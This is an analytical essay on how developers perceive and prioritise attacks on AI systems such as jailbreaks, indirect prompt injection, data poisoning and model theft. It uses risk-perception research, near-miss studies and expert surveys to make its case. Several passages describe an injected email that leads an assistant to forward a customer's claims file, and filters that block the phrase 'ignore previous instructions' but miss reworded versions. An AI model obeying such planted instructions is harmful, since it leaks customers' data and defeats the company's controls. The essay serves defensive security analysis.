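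*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) asked 960 people in the United States which failures of generative AI they knew about and how likely they thought those failures were. Participants named a wide range of risks, but the survey suggests that people can use these tools competently without knowing about harms in how companies develop them. Similarly, daily use of a chatbot may teach someone a lot about jailbreaks without teaching them anything about poisoning, which happens before the chatbot exists.

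Another survey, *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), had participants rate their concern about twelve named risks, such as job displacement, and then judge ten concrete scenarios, such as automation in a factory. This approach could separate the effect of an attack's well-known name from concern about the attack itself. Researchers could ask some developers to rate their concern about "prompt injection" and ask others, without naming the attack, to rate their concern about an email that gets an assistant to forward a customer's file.

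In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected average ratings of 1,004 risks, including artificial intelligence. The nine psychometric scales explained 82% of the variation in average perceived risk. But the ratings did not fully reproduce the two dimensions, dread and the unknown, found in early studies. One dread-like dimension dominated and had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk, while the second explained only slightly more of the variation in the ratings than the third, fourth or fifth. The dominant dimension was at least as closely related as the second to ratings of how new and how unknown a risk was. The separation between dread and the unknown in early studies may partly reflect their short lists of hazards.

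Nurse and colleagues (2011), cited in *The Social and Psychological Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (Bada and Nurse, 2019), found that people judge online risks mainly by whether they can control or avoid the risk, how much they dread the consequences, how unfamiliar the risk is and how soon it would affect them. Bada and Nurse write that one reason a risk becomes familiar is that it often appears in the media. But by the availability heuristic, the same coverage should make the risk seem *more* likely.

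Both effects could happen at once, because news coverage can make a hazard better known and also make it seem more catastrophic. Skiing, mountain climbing and private flying seemed more catastrophic in 2013 than in 1978. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that recent news of avalanches and plane crashes was partly responsible, but this is an after-the-fact explanation that they did not test. Wide publicity about a jailbreak that helped someone commit a serious crime might likewise increase dread of jailbreaks more than it reduced the sense that they are unknown.

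### Where four attacks might go on the map

The placements below are reasoned estimates, not measurements, of how a developer like Ines would rate four attacks. The last column gives a reason to disagree with each one. The original scales include questions about death, so "dread" here instead means fear of severe, widespread harm that the company could not control.

| Attack | Dread | Unknown | Why someone might disagree |
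|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Low | Low | The forbidden answer might help someone build a weapon |
| Indirect prompt injection | Medium | Medium to high | With no power to act, the assistant can do little damage |
| Data poisoning | Medium | High | One poisoned model might serve millions of people |
| Model theft | Low to medium | Medium | A stolen model might give criminals dangerous abilities |

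Jailbreaks seem like a known risk because the attacker and the developer can both see the result immediately. But the scales measure how well the people exposed to a risk understand it separately from how well scientists understand it. Ines can explain how a jailbreak works, while researchers still can't reliably prevent one. If she thinks about the lack of reliable prevention, she may rate jailbreaks much higher on the unknown dimension.

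The priority of indirect injection depends on what the system can do. An injected request for a limerick is silly, but the same attack on an assistant that can approve insurance claims would be expensive, and the customer whose claim it altered might not find out for weeks. Eighteen quiet months might also make the attack feel old to Ines, even though she knows very little about it.

Data poisoning is slow and hard to observe, which puts it high on the unknown dimension. Its dread rating is harder to guess because it depends on which example people have in mind. Someone who imagines a hidden flaw in a model used by many hospitals will dread data poisoning far more than someone who remembers the chatbot Tay as an embarrassing episode that ended within a day.

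Model theft can seem familiar because companies have stolen each other's secrets for centuries. Copying a model by sending it thousands of queries is less familiar, because the copier never obtains the original model. The owner may also worry about theft more than the public does, since the public might expect it to lead only to a cheaper chatbot.

If dread matters most, as it did for the 30 older hazards, developers with these views would worry most about poisoning and indirect injection. Jailbreaks would rank low mainly because they seem less disastrous, and familiarity would make only a small difference. A developer who fears weapons more than fraud could easily reverse the order.

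The map might also not work for a list made up entirely of attacks on AI systems, because the hazards would be so similar. Splitting nuclear power into parts such as uranium mining and reactor accidents hardly changed the dimensions, but the full list of hazards was still very varied. Slovic and colleagues left open whether the same dimensions would appear if every item belonged to one category, such as railway accidents.

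### When a new attack resembles an old one

A new hazard can also feel familiar because it reminds people of an old one. Johnson and Tversky, whose work Slovic and colleagues describe, found that people's direct judgements of how similar hazards were often differed from what their ratings on risk scales implied. For instance, people thought homicide was similar to war and terrorism, although they rated it very differently. Johnson and Tversky suggested that such resemblances affect how people respond to new evidence. After someone poisoned packets of the painkiller Tylenol, people seemed to fear other over-the-counter medicines but not food, which is also easy to tamper with.

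Prompt injection may seem familiar in this way to anyone who knows SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 warning from the National Cyber Security Centre, David C considers the comparison dangerous because SQL injection has a dependable fix. A developer can use a "parameterised query", which sends the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

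A language model doesn't separate commands from data, because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. Developers can mark an incoming email as data and train the model to ignore commands inside it, but the model may still obey them. Blocking phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" doesn't solve this either, because an attacker can keep rewording the command.

David C recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant that has real powers but can always be tricked by outsiders. The practical response is to limit those powers. For example, when Ines's assistant reads a stranger's email, it should have no more access to the company's systems than the stranger does.

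Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection could therefore make it seem less risky than it is, because people may overestimate what a fix achieves. Suppose, with invented figures, that prompt injection would cost Ines's company $400,000 a year. She installs a filter and, with SQL injection in mind, assumes it removes 95% of the loss, leaving $20,000. If the filter really removes 30%, the remaining loss is $280,000, yet she would rank prompt injection below a different problem with an expected loss of $100,000. Even so, tighter access might be a better remedy than more red-teaming.

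Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection can also raise concern. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that the NCSC had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and safer defaults made them rare only after a decade of break-ins and data leaks. Engineers who remember those years may take the comparison as a warning, while those who started work later may think of SQL injection mainly as a solved problem.

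## What harm, near misses and uneventful exposure do to concern

Psychometric ratings describe how people in general see a hazard. Ines also has her own experience of eighteen months in which her assistant read emails from strangers and she noticed no harm. Research on how people learn from such experience predicts that most people will worry too little about rare disasters. The few who have suffered one may worry more, though often only for a while.

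### Learning the odds by trying

People can learn about a risk from a description or from experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) uses vaccination as an example. Parents can read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine. Their doctor knows the same figure but has also vaccinated many children, probably without ever seeing a seizure, so the parents and the doctor may disagree about the vaccine.

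The researchers asked 100 students in Israel to choose between pairs of gambles for small amounts of real money. Half the students read the odds and the payoffs. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each press produced a random outcome from one of the gambles. They could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real.

One of the six problems resembles a decision about security spending. Students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is a slightly larger loss on average (3.2 points). Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by pressing buttons. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if rare outcomes influence people less when they learn from experience than when they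 read a description.

Most students pressed the buttons too few times to learn the odds. The median was 15 presses across both buttons, and on average 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the possible loss of 32, all twelve students who saw that loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the thirteen who saw it at least as often as expected.

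Small samples lead more people to underestimate a rare risk than to overestimate it. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss, about 392 will see fewer than the expected two losses, 285 will see exactly two, and 323 will see more. Recent draws also influenced the students more than early ones. The second half of a student's draws correctly predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half 59%. A rare event is unlikely to have happened recently, so the greater weight on recent draws also reduces its influence.

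### Sampling error or too little weight

Fox, the psychologist behind the course-evaluation study, disagreed with this interpretation. Fox and Hadar (2006) argued in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory* that the students had mostly responded sensibly to what they saw. Prospect theory, a leading account of how people choose between risks, holds that people give small probabilities more weight than they deserve. Fox and Hadar took the original data and replaced the true odds with the frequencies each student had seen, and most choices then fitted prospect theory.

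One of the gambles offered a 2.5% chance of winning 32 points. If 100 people try it eight times each, about 82 of them will see only zeros. It is hard to say that these people gave the prize too little weight, since they never saw it.

Fox and Hadar repeated the experiment with 46 students, who also estimated the odds. Their estimates closely matched what they had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97. Prospect theory was violated by 60% of choices when it was applied to the true odds, but 63% agreed with it when it was applied to the students' own estimates. Fox and Hadar concluded that the effect comes almost entirely from sampling error. They have strong evidence that people estimate accurately from what they have seen, but weaker evidence about how people then weigh those estimates, since a coin toss would match the theory's prediction half the time.

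Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that sampling error does not fully explain the underweighting. Experience can also change the choices of people who already know the odds. When people choose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a one-in-20 chance of losing 20, they tend to choose the sure loss at first but prefer the gamble after fewer than five rounds of feedback.

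On either account, most teams exposed to a rare attack will worry about it less than the true odds justify, but the remedy depends on which account is right. If Ines is too calm only because her own sample is small, hearing about incidents at other companies should correct her. But if people discount rare events even when they know the odds, better figures may not be enough.

### What a clean record can rule out

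Suppose an assistant like Ines's has a 1% chance of a harmful incident each quarter, and that quarters are independent. The chance of two years without an incident is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. Out of 100 companies running such assistants, about 92 would have no incidents, even though they faced the same risk as the other eight.

A clean record is also compatible with much higher risks. A company with a 31% chance of an incident each quarter would still have about a 5% chance of getting through eight quarters without one, because (1 − 0.31)⁸ ≈ 0.05. By the usual 95% standard, eight clean quarters therefore rule out only rates above about 31%.

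| Time without an incident | Chance of this if the quarterly risk is 1% | Highest quarterly risk not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 96% | 53% |
| 2 years | 92% | 31% |
| 5 years | 82% | 14% |
| 10 years | 67% | 7% |

Ruling out a quarterly risk above 1% would take 299 clean quarters, or about 75 years.

Ines should still take her record into account. Suppose she initially thinks the quarterly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, an average of 5.5%. Eight clean quarters are about twice as likely if the risk is 1%, so the chance that it is 10% falls from 50% to 32%, and her average estimate falls to 3.9%. If nothing else has changed, she should cut the attack's priority by about 30%. Uneventful exposure deflates the attack's rank only if she cuts its priority by more than that.

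The calculation also assumes that she would notice every incident. If she noticed only three in ten, and one happened every quarter, she would have a 5.8% chance of noticing none in two years (0.7⁸), so she could not rule out even that rate at the 95% standard.

Past quarters may also be a poor guide to future ones. An assistant that could only draft replies last year may be able to approve claims this year, which gives attackers a better reason to try. The earlier quarters then reflect a lower risk than the current one.

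### When disaster almost happens

A clean record may contain near misses, events that could easily have ended in disaster but by chance did not. For example, a wildfire might turn away from a house when the wind shifts. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures, because managers count them as successes and feel safer afterwards. They distinguished how risky a situation feels from its calculable statistical risk.

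Newswise describes two experiments that Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin later ran with members of the public and professional risk experts. In the first, participants decided how much flood insurance to buy. Those who had experienced a near miss with flood damage bought less than those who had not, and some bought none. In the second, participants who had escaped disaster by chance were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane, even though the information they received indicated a high risk. The experts showed the same effect as the public, so training may not protect a security team from it.

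A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, examined why people are underprepared for familiar hazards. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect and encouraged them to protect themselves. The pattern held for household evacuations, Caribbean cruises in the hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. Schneier (2015) shared the findings with readers interested in computer security in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*.

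In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), participants who were told about an earlier near miss with no bad consequences took fewer precautions than those told nothing about the past or those told about a near miss with obvious bad consequences. The harmless near miss made them more optimistic in general but did not change their appetite for risk. In *Close encounters*, an article for disaster planners, Dillon suggests that near misses mainly change how dangerous an event seems, rather than how likely people think it is. Ines could therefore expect as many injection attempts as before and still worry about them less.

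Most of these experiments used hypothetical decisions, and evidence from real life is less consistent. Dillon cites Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's study of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead, but this false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* surveyed agricultural students in Ireland, of whom 106 had had a close call on a farm in the past year. Depending on the type of risk, between 78% and 91% of these students reported higher perceived risk. A close call with a bull may be hard to interpret as a success. Students who do more dangerous work may also have more close calls and rightly see more risk.

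The experiment closest to AI security also found that a near miss can make people more cautious. In *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas*, Rosoff, Cui and John (2013) asked people to choose between safer and riskier responses to computer-security problems. A previous near miss made people significantly more likely to choose the safer response when the problem described the outcomes as gains.

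### Two ways to read a blocked injection

If a filter at Ines's company stops an email containing a hidden instruction to forward a customer's claims file, Ines could take this as proof that the filter works. She could instead conclude that someone is attacking her assistant and that slightly different wording might have succeeded. According to the near-miss research, the first conclusion should lower her concern and the second should raise it.

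What Ines should conclude depends on why the attack failed. If the assistant had no permission to forward files, no wording of the attack could have worked, and she has some reason to feel safe. If the filter caught the attack only because it recognised the phrase "ignore previous instructions", she was lucky. She can find out which by rewording the message and sending it again in a test environment, a form of red-teaming that takes little effort.

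Developers who know a filter's block rate can use the number of attacks it blocked to estimate how many got through. A monthly report of 700 blocked injections may reassure managers, but if the filter stops 70% of injections, about 300 others reached the assistant.

Airlines have a lot of practice in learning from near misses, but they learn selectively. According to the aviation news site 50skyshades, Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley used data from 1990 to 2007 and found that airlines learned from a near miss if it belonged to a recognised category that they knew had caused accidents before. Airlines risked wasting the information in other near misses. If AI developers behave the same way, they will give blocked injections little attention, however many the logs contain, until injections have a reputation for causing serious losses. In *Close calls in cyberspace*, van Steen, Wolbers and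 colleagues (2026) propose using near misses to strengthen cybersecurity, which would mean studying blocked injections before a major loss.

### Normalisation of deviance

Complacency can also become part of how an organisation works. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process by which people in an organisation come to accept departures from proper practice. Her best-known case is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the design did not allow for any such damage. Each shuttle still returned, and NASA gradually came to accept some damage.

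The researchers who studied airlines also cite Southwest Flight 1455 as a case of a risky practice becoming common because it had caused no obvious harm. According to Georgetown University, where Dillon and Tinsley work, the pilots made a steep, fast "slam dunk" landing at Burbank, California, in March 2000. The plane crashed through a metal fence, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station.

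In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December 2025 essay on Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to companies that sell AI products. He warns that the industry may repeat the cultural failures behind the *Challenger* disaster. Language models don't reliably follow instructions, especially when an attacker has hidden other instructions in the text they read. Yet companies increasingly let a model's output trigger actions with real consequences. These actions usually go well, so companies become less careful or stop having a person check them. He writes that they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

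Willison (2025), commenting on the essay, had long shared this worry and asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection while there were no headline-grabbing cases of real economic harm. This fits the research on experience, since a developer may know exactly how an attack works and still not feel threatened. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* (2026) makes a similar point about natural hazards, citing a study in which people who came through California's Loma Prieta earthquake without much damage tended to assume that the aftershocks would also do them little harm. They were well aware of the hazard but had learned to see it as manageable.

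Rehberger and Willison offer informed arguments rather than measurements. To show that clean records are causing companies to relax, researchers would have to separate the effect of those records from other reasons for removing a safeguard, such as better models or customers' complaints about delays. The historical examples are also a biased sample, because people investigate an organisation's habits after a disaster but seldom study organisations that relaxed a rule and were right to do so.

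A company can also have good reasons to release a product with a known flaw. Nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so a company that waits for a complete fix will never release an assistant that reads email. Suppose having an employee approve everything Ines's assistant does would cost $150,000 a year and prevent an expected loss of $40,000. Skipping the approvals would then be reasonable, even if an attack later succeeded.

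Whether it is reasonable depends on the evidence for the $40,000 estimate. If an incident would cost $1 million, a 1% risk each quarter means an expected loss of $40,000 a year. But two clean years don't rule out a quarterly risk of 31%, which would make the expected loss about $1.2 million. Ines needs other evidence for the lower figure, such as test results, incidents at similar companies or strict limits on what the assistant can do. Documenting the decision isn't enough either. In Vaughan's account, NASA's engineers and managers used the agency's formal procedures for accepting risks when they accepted the damaged seals.

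### After a breach

If people learn mainly from their own experience, suffering a security breach should make them more careful. In earlier research, some software developers and teams became more aware of security after a breach, but one developer described an organisation that essentially ignored one. Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2025) surveyed 863 developers who worked in organisations to investigate this in *ImmediateShortTerm3MthsAfterThatLOL*.

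About 30% of the developers surveyed reported a breach in code they had written, and a similar share reported one in their organisation or team. More than half of these people reported a long-term change in how much they or their organisation prioritised security, but in about 45% of cases the breach had only a short-term effect or none.

Attention could fade because the breach is no longer recent, much as the students tended to rely on their latest draws. But the developers' comments suggest other explanations. One wrote that they were not allowed the time to prioritise security. Another said that a breach gets management's attention, while engineers already know what is important but usually don't get to work on it. A third reported no improvement because security was already a high priority. A report of "no change" can therefore mean indifference, lack of time or good existing practice.

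These answers rely on developers' memories and their own judgement of whether they had changed. Ryan and colleagues recruited them mainly through social media, and people interested in security may have been more likely to take part. Some of the 70% who reported no breach in their own code may have had one without knowing. The question about their organisation offered "don't know" as an answer, and 27% chose it.

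The survey measured the priority of security as a whole, not the ranking of attacks within it. After a data leak, a company might double all its testing, leaving the order unchanged, or spend all the extra time on leaks. A survey of AI practitioners by Grosse and colleagues also linked past exposure to attacks with the number of defences in place, but it does not show which attacks those organisations tested first.

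### Many demonstrations and no harm

A developer may have seen dozens of demonstrations of an attack but never been harmed by it. The demonstrations should make the attack seem common, while the lack of harm should make it seem less dangerous, so the two kinds of familiarity have opposite effects on its priority.

Whether a developer overrates or underrates jailbreaks depends on the size of each effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that demonstrations lead a developer to overestimate the frequency of jailbreaks by 50%, while years without harm lead it to underestimate the damage from each one by half. Its estimate of the total damage is then 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times the true figure, so jailbreaks seem less important than they are. If it underestimates the damage from each one by only a fifth, the estimate is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times the true figure, and jailbreaks seem more important than they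 are.

How a team presents a successful red-team attack could affect whether managers become more or less concerned. If the report lists the attack as "found and fixed", managers may conclude that the system works. They may be more likely to see a disaster that almost happened if the report shows which customer's file would have leaked and how long an outsider would have needed to get it.

People in the same company may also have very different experiences of attacks. A red-teamer who breaks the assistant every week has seen many recent attacks succeed, while the manager who decides how much time to spend on testing may have seen only eighteen months without a complaint. Like the parents and the doctor, they could look at the same figures and disagree about what to do.

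## How expert and lay judgements of risk differ

A red-teamer and a manager may rank attacks differently because they have seen different things, or because only one of them is an expert. Experts sometimes estimate dangers more accurately than the public, but they have biases of their own, and it is hard to say who counts as an expert on attacks as different as jailbreaks and data poisoning. Asking an expert may therefore not reliably correct for the effects of fame and complacency on a company's ranking.

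### Why experts ranked nuclear power twentieth

In the best-known comparison, *Rating the Risks*, three lay groups and a group of 15 professional risk assessors ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. The lay groups were League of Women Voters members, students and members of a business club. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, while the business club ranked it eighth and the experts twentieth. The experts also considered police work and mountain climbing much less risky than the lay groups did, and X-rays, surgery and swimming more risky.

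The researchers then found technical estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' average risk ratings correlated 0.92 with these estimates, compared with 0.62 for the League members, 0.56 for the business club and 0.50 for the students. The experts seem to have treated an activity's risk as more or less the same as the number of people it kills in a year.

The experts' average ratings of dread, control, newness and the other characteristics were much like those of the lay groups, but none of these characteristics was related to how risky the experts thought a hazard was. For the League members and students, a combination of dread, the likely deadliness of a mishap, and their own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years predicted perceived risk almost perfectly.

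The possibility of a disaster may explain most of the disagreement about nuclear power. Almost 40% of respondents expected it to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year was disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. The Reactor Safety Study, a US government assessment from 1975, had concluded that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people promptly and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any year. Such an accident adds less than 0.002 deaths to an average year (3,300 ÷ 2,000,000). Someone who worries about the worst year may therefore put this risk at the top of the list, even though it hardly matters to someone who counts average deaths.

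A common interpretation of these results is that experts judge risk by expected deaths, while lay people use broader criteria. Slovic and colleagues list factors missing from tables of average deaths, including whether people can control a risk, whether it threatens future generations, and whether those who bear it get a fair share of the benefits. People who care about these factors may rank hazards differently from experts without being wrong about the death rates.

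Two developers could likewise agree on every fact about two attacks and still disagree about which is worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that jailbreaks cost a company $300,000 every year, while poisoning has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 million in damage, an average of $200,000 a year. A developer who goes by expected loss will worry more about jailbreaks, and one who gives extra weight to disasters may worry more about poisoning. If testing would remove the same share of each loss, jailbreaks have the higher warranted priority, and the second developer is giving poisoning too much. But the second developer could be right if the $20 million leaves out some of the harm, for instance to patients of a hospital that uses the poisoned model.

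### The case against a simple divide

*Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) evaluated the nine studies that had compared experts with the public. It found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the more recent ones, the experts also differed from the lay participants in social and demographic characteristics related to perceived risk. If most of the experts are highly educated men, for example, their answers may differ from the public's because of sex or education rather than expertise.

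Evidence on accuracy was especially limited. *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe) reports that only one earlier study had checked experts' and lay people's judgements of the size of risks against real death rates. Its experts were a mixed group of 15, none of whom could have specialised in all the hazards they judged, which included handguns, X-rays and mountain climbing. They may have done well because their work had taught them the national mortality statistics that the researchers used to measure accuracy. Nobody has comparable statistics for attacks on AI systems, so experts on those attacks can't become more accurate by learning them.

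Sjöberg argues that experts and the public give risks similar ratings, and that similar factors explain those ratings. He makes an exception for risks that experts are responsible for managing, which they rate far lower than the public does.

CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* describes a 1994 study of specialists in nuclear waste and radiation. They rated every hazard of nuclear technology as low, but they rated radon, a naturally occurring radioactive gas, as high as the public did. General familiarity with radiation therefore doesn't seem to explain their low ratings of nuclear technology. However, radon is an established cause of lung cancer, so the specialists may have been right about both.

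People who manage a risk might rate it lower than the public does because they know the safeguards, feel in control, or were never worried about it. Only knowing the safeguards is a good reason to rate it lower. The difference also doesn't show that managers underestimate the risk, since the public may overestimate it.

Cases with a known answer provide better evidence of experts' mistakes. The mechanics who overlooked the causes missing from a diagram of car trouble had an average of about 15 years' experience. Slovic and colleagues also describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each engineer gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it. If each range had really had a 50% chance, and the engineers' errors were independent, the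 probability of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128.

Similarly, a committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study was certain that the study had understated its uncertainty, but could not say by how much. The odds of two million to one therefore deserve less confidence than their precision suggests. An overconfident expert can overestimate a risk as well as underestimate it, so overconfidence doesn't necessarily mean too little concern. Lay people are overconfident too. When people gave odds of at least a million to one that they had correctly picked the more common of two causes of death, they were right only 90% of the time.

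Expertise can still improve accuracy. *Effects of expertise and experience on risk judgments* (1983) compared 23 physicians with 93 undergraduates on the risks of several diseases. The physicians were substantially more accurate, but they systematically overestimated the risks. The more coverage a disease received in medical journals, the higher the physicians' estimates of the risk of dying from it. This suggests that professional reading may bias experts' judgements much as newspaper coverage can bias lay people's, but the correlation doesn't prove that reading the journals caused the errors, since journals may give more space to deadlier diseases. An AI security specialist who reads ten papers on jailbreaks for every one on model theft could similarly overrate the risk of jailbreaks.

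The difference between expert and public judgements of risk also varies with the hazard, and experts are sometimes more concerned than the public. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which health experts considered risks such as smoking and obesity more serious than the public did. For hurricanes, experts and residents of high-risk areas often largely agree.

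### AI experts and the public

Brauner and colleagues surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public about what AI might do in the next ten years. Each person rated 15 of 71 short scenarios on qualities including likelihood, risk and usefulness. On a scale from −100 to 100, the experts' average risk rating was 19 and the public's was 35. However, the experts rated several scenarios as riskier than the public did.

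| Scenario | Risk rated by experts | Risk rated by the public |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | 78 | 68 |
| AI knows everything about me | 74 | 61 |
| AI supervises our behaviour in public | 62 | 46 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | 44 | 57 |
| AI drives cars independently | −11 | 36 |
| AI flies aeroplanes autonomously | −13 | 37 |

In these examples, the experts worried more than the public about people using AI to harm or watch others, and less about AI acting on its own. They also rated criminal misuse as more likely, at 91 on average compared with the public's 68. If AI developers share these views, they may take attackers more seriously than their general optimism about AI suggests.

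The figures for single scenarios are uncertain because only about 25 experts on average judged each one (119 × 15 ÷ 71). A ten-point gap on criminal misuse could easily be due to chance. The expert and public samples also differ in the kind of ways Rowe and Wright warned about. Of the 119 experts, 93 were men, while slightly more than half of the public sample were women. The experts' median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. The researchers recruited the experts partly through their own professional networks, and 62 of the experts described their knowledge of AI as "basic" or "well-informed" rather than expert.

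Brauner and colleagues also conclude that experts give risk less weight than the public does when judging whether AI is good or bad overall. When they compared individuals, perceived risk had about half as much effect on the experts' overall opinion as on the public's. But when they compared scenarios, the effect was almost the same in both groups. If experts do give risk less weight, a developer might consider an attack dangerous and still give it a low priority because the feature it exploits is so useful.

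*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger American comparison, in which the public worried most about impersonation and the experts about inaccurate information. In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found among the authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences. Of the public, 78% were extremely or very concerned about people using AI for impersonation, compared with 65% of the experts. For the misuse of personal information, the figures were about 70% of the public and 60% of the experts, and for AI giving people inaccurate information, 66% and 70%. The widest gap was over job losses, which greatly worried 56% of the public and 25% of the experts.

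In the Pew results, 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. The larger share of men among the experts explains only a small part of this gap. Among the experts, 53% of men and 30% of women were more excited than concerned, which implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the experts' overall figure would fall to about 42%, still far above the public's. Age, education and the fact that enthusiasts are more likely to make a career in AI could explain more of the gap.

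Among the experts, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. This difference fits Sjöberg's observation that people see less risk in what they manage, although company staff may also know more about their employers' precautions.

Neither survey asked about particular attacks on AI systems. Impersonation and criminal misuse are mostly things people do with AI, sometimes after a jailbreak, whereas an indirect prompt injection is an attack on the AI system itself. An expert could be very worried about deepfakes without ever having thought about hidden instructions in an email.

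### Who is the expert on an attack?

Security specialists might be a better comparison group than AI researchers. Brauner and colleagues summarise a 2015 study by Elena and Johnson of how experts and the public view cloud computing. The experts had a more nuanced view of the risks, particularly to data security and integrity, while the public were more likely to feel a general dread of an unfamiliar, abstract technology.

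If the same holds for AI assistants, a customer of Ines's insurance company may have a vague fear that somebody will "hack the AI". A security specialist would separate the risk that an outsider reads a claims file from the risk that an outsider alters one. The specialist could easily be more worried than the customer about someone reading the file and less worried about someone altering it.

But attacks on AI systems draw on several professions, and an expert in one may be a lay person in another. Three people who might advise Ines illustrate this. Their strengths and blind spots are plausible guesses rather than survey findings.

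A machine-learning engineer knows how training data shapes a model and so will readily understand data poisoning, but may have little experience of opponents who adapt. If a filter stops 99% of injected instructions, an attacker who can send 100 different messages, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), even though 99% looks excellent as a test score.

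A security engineer expects attackers to keep trying, but may assume that prompt injection, like SQL injection, has a dependable fix.

A professional jailbreaker may know more about jailbreaks than either engineer but no more about data poisoning than the average developer. Even their knowledge of jailbreaks is limited, because daily practice teaches them a lot about how often jailbreaks succeed but little about how much harm they do.

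How much priority an attack deserves depends on several quantities, and each of these people knows some of them better than others. The security engineer may have the best idea of how often attackers will try, and the jailbreaker of how often they will succeed. Ines knows how much a leaked claims file would harm her company and its customers. The machine-learning engineer can best judge whether a fix will last. Each of them could be an expert on one of these quantities and still rank the attacks poorly.

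Responsibility could also affect judgements of risk more than profession does. The people who decide what to test often helped to build the system or will have to answer for its failures, so they are managing the risk as well as judging it. If Sjöberg's exception applies to them, they may see less danger than an equally knowledgeable outsider would. An outside red-teaming firm has an incentive to see more danger, since it earns money when its customers worry.

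### Errors in both directions

Lay people can overrate a danger because it is famous or frightening, but they can also worry too little. Slovic and colleagues use driving as an example. Most people consider themselves better than average drivers, and experience seems to confirm this because even a careless driver makes trip after trip without an accident. Slovic and colleagues estimate that a fatal accident happens about once in 3.5 million trips. Over 50 years and 40,000 trips, however, a driver has about a 1% chance of dying in an accident and about a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury. In a small pilot study, people who considered this lifetime risk looked more favourably on seat belts than people who considered the risk of a single trip.

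Experts can also err in both directions. The table gives a likely mechanism for each kind of error and the best evidence for it. All the evidence comes from other hazards, so each cell is a prediction when applied to jailbreaks and prompt injections.

| | Inflation: judged risk is too high | Deflation: judged risk is too low |
|---|---|---|
| **Lay people** | **Mechanism:** dramatic cases come to mind easily. **Evidence:** Americans overestimated deaths from tornadoes and homicide, but Pachur's reanalysis of three studies found no general bias of this kind. | **Mechanism:** long experience without harm seems to prove that an activity is safe. **Evidence:** careless drivers see themselves as skilled, and most students in the button-pressing experiments saw rare outcomes too seldom. |
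| **Experts** | **Mechanism:** professional reading makes some dangers prominent. **Evidence:** physicians overestimated disease risks and gave higher estimates for diseases with more journal coverage. | **Mechanism:** experts feel in control of risks they manage, and overlook causes missing from their list. **Evidence:** Sjöberg found much lower ratings for managed risks, and mechanics barely noticed missing causes of car trouble. |

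The evidence that expertise raises judgements of risk is a correlation from one small study. The evidence that expertise lowers them also has weaknesses. Sjöberg's comparison has no true value to check against, so it can't show whether the experts or the public were more accurate. The mechanics' errors can be checked against a benchmark, but they concern causes left out of a diagram, so they are more relevant to neglected attacks such as poisoning than to famous ones such as jailbreaks.

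One person can make several of these errors at once. A jailbreaker may overrate jailbreaks after reading about them all day, forget poisoned training data because it isn't on the company's threat list, and feel too safe about hidden instructions because they are familiar.

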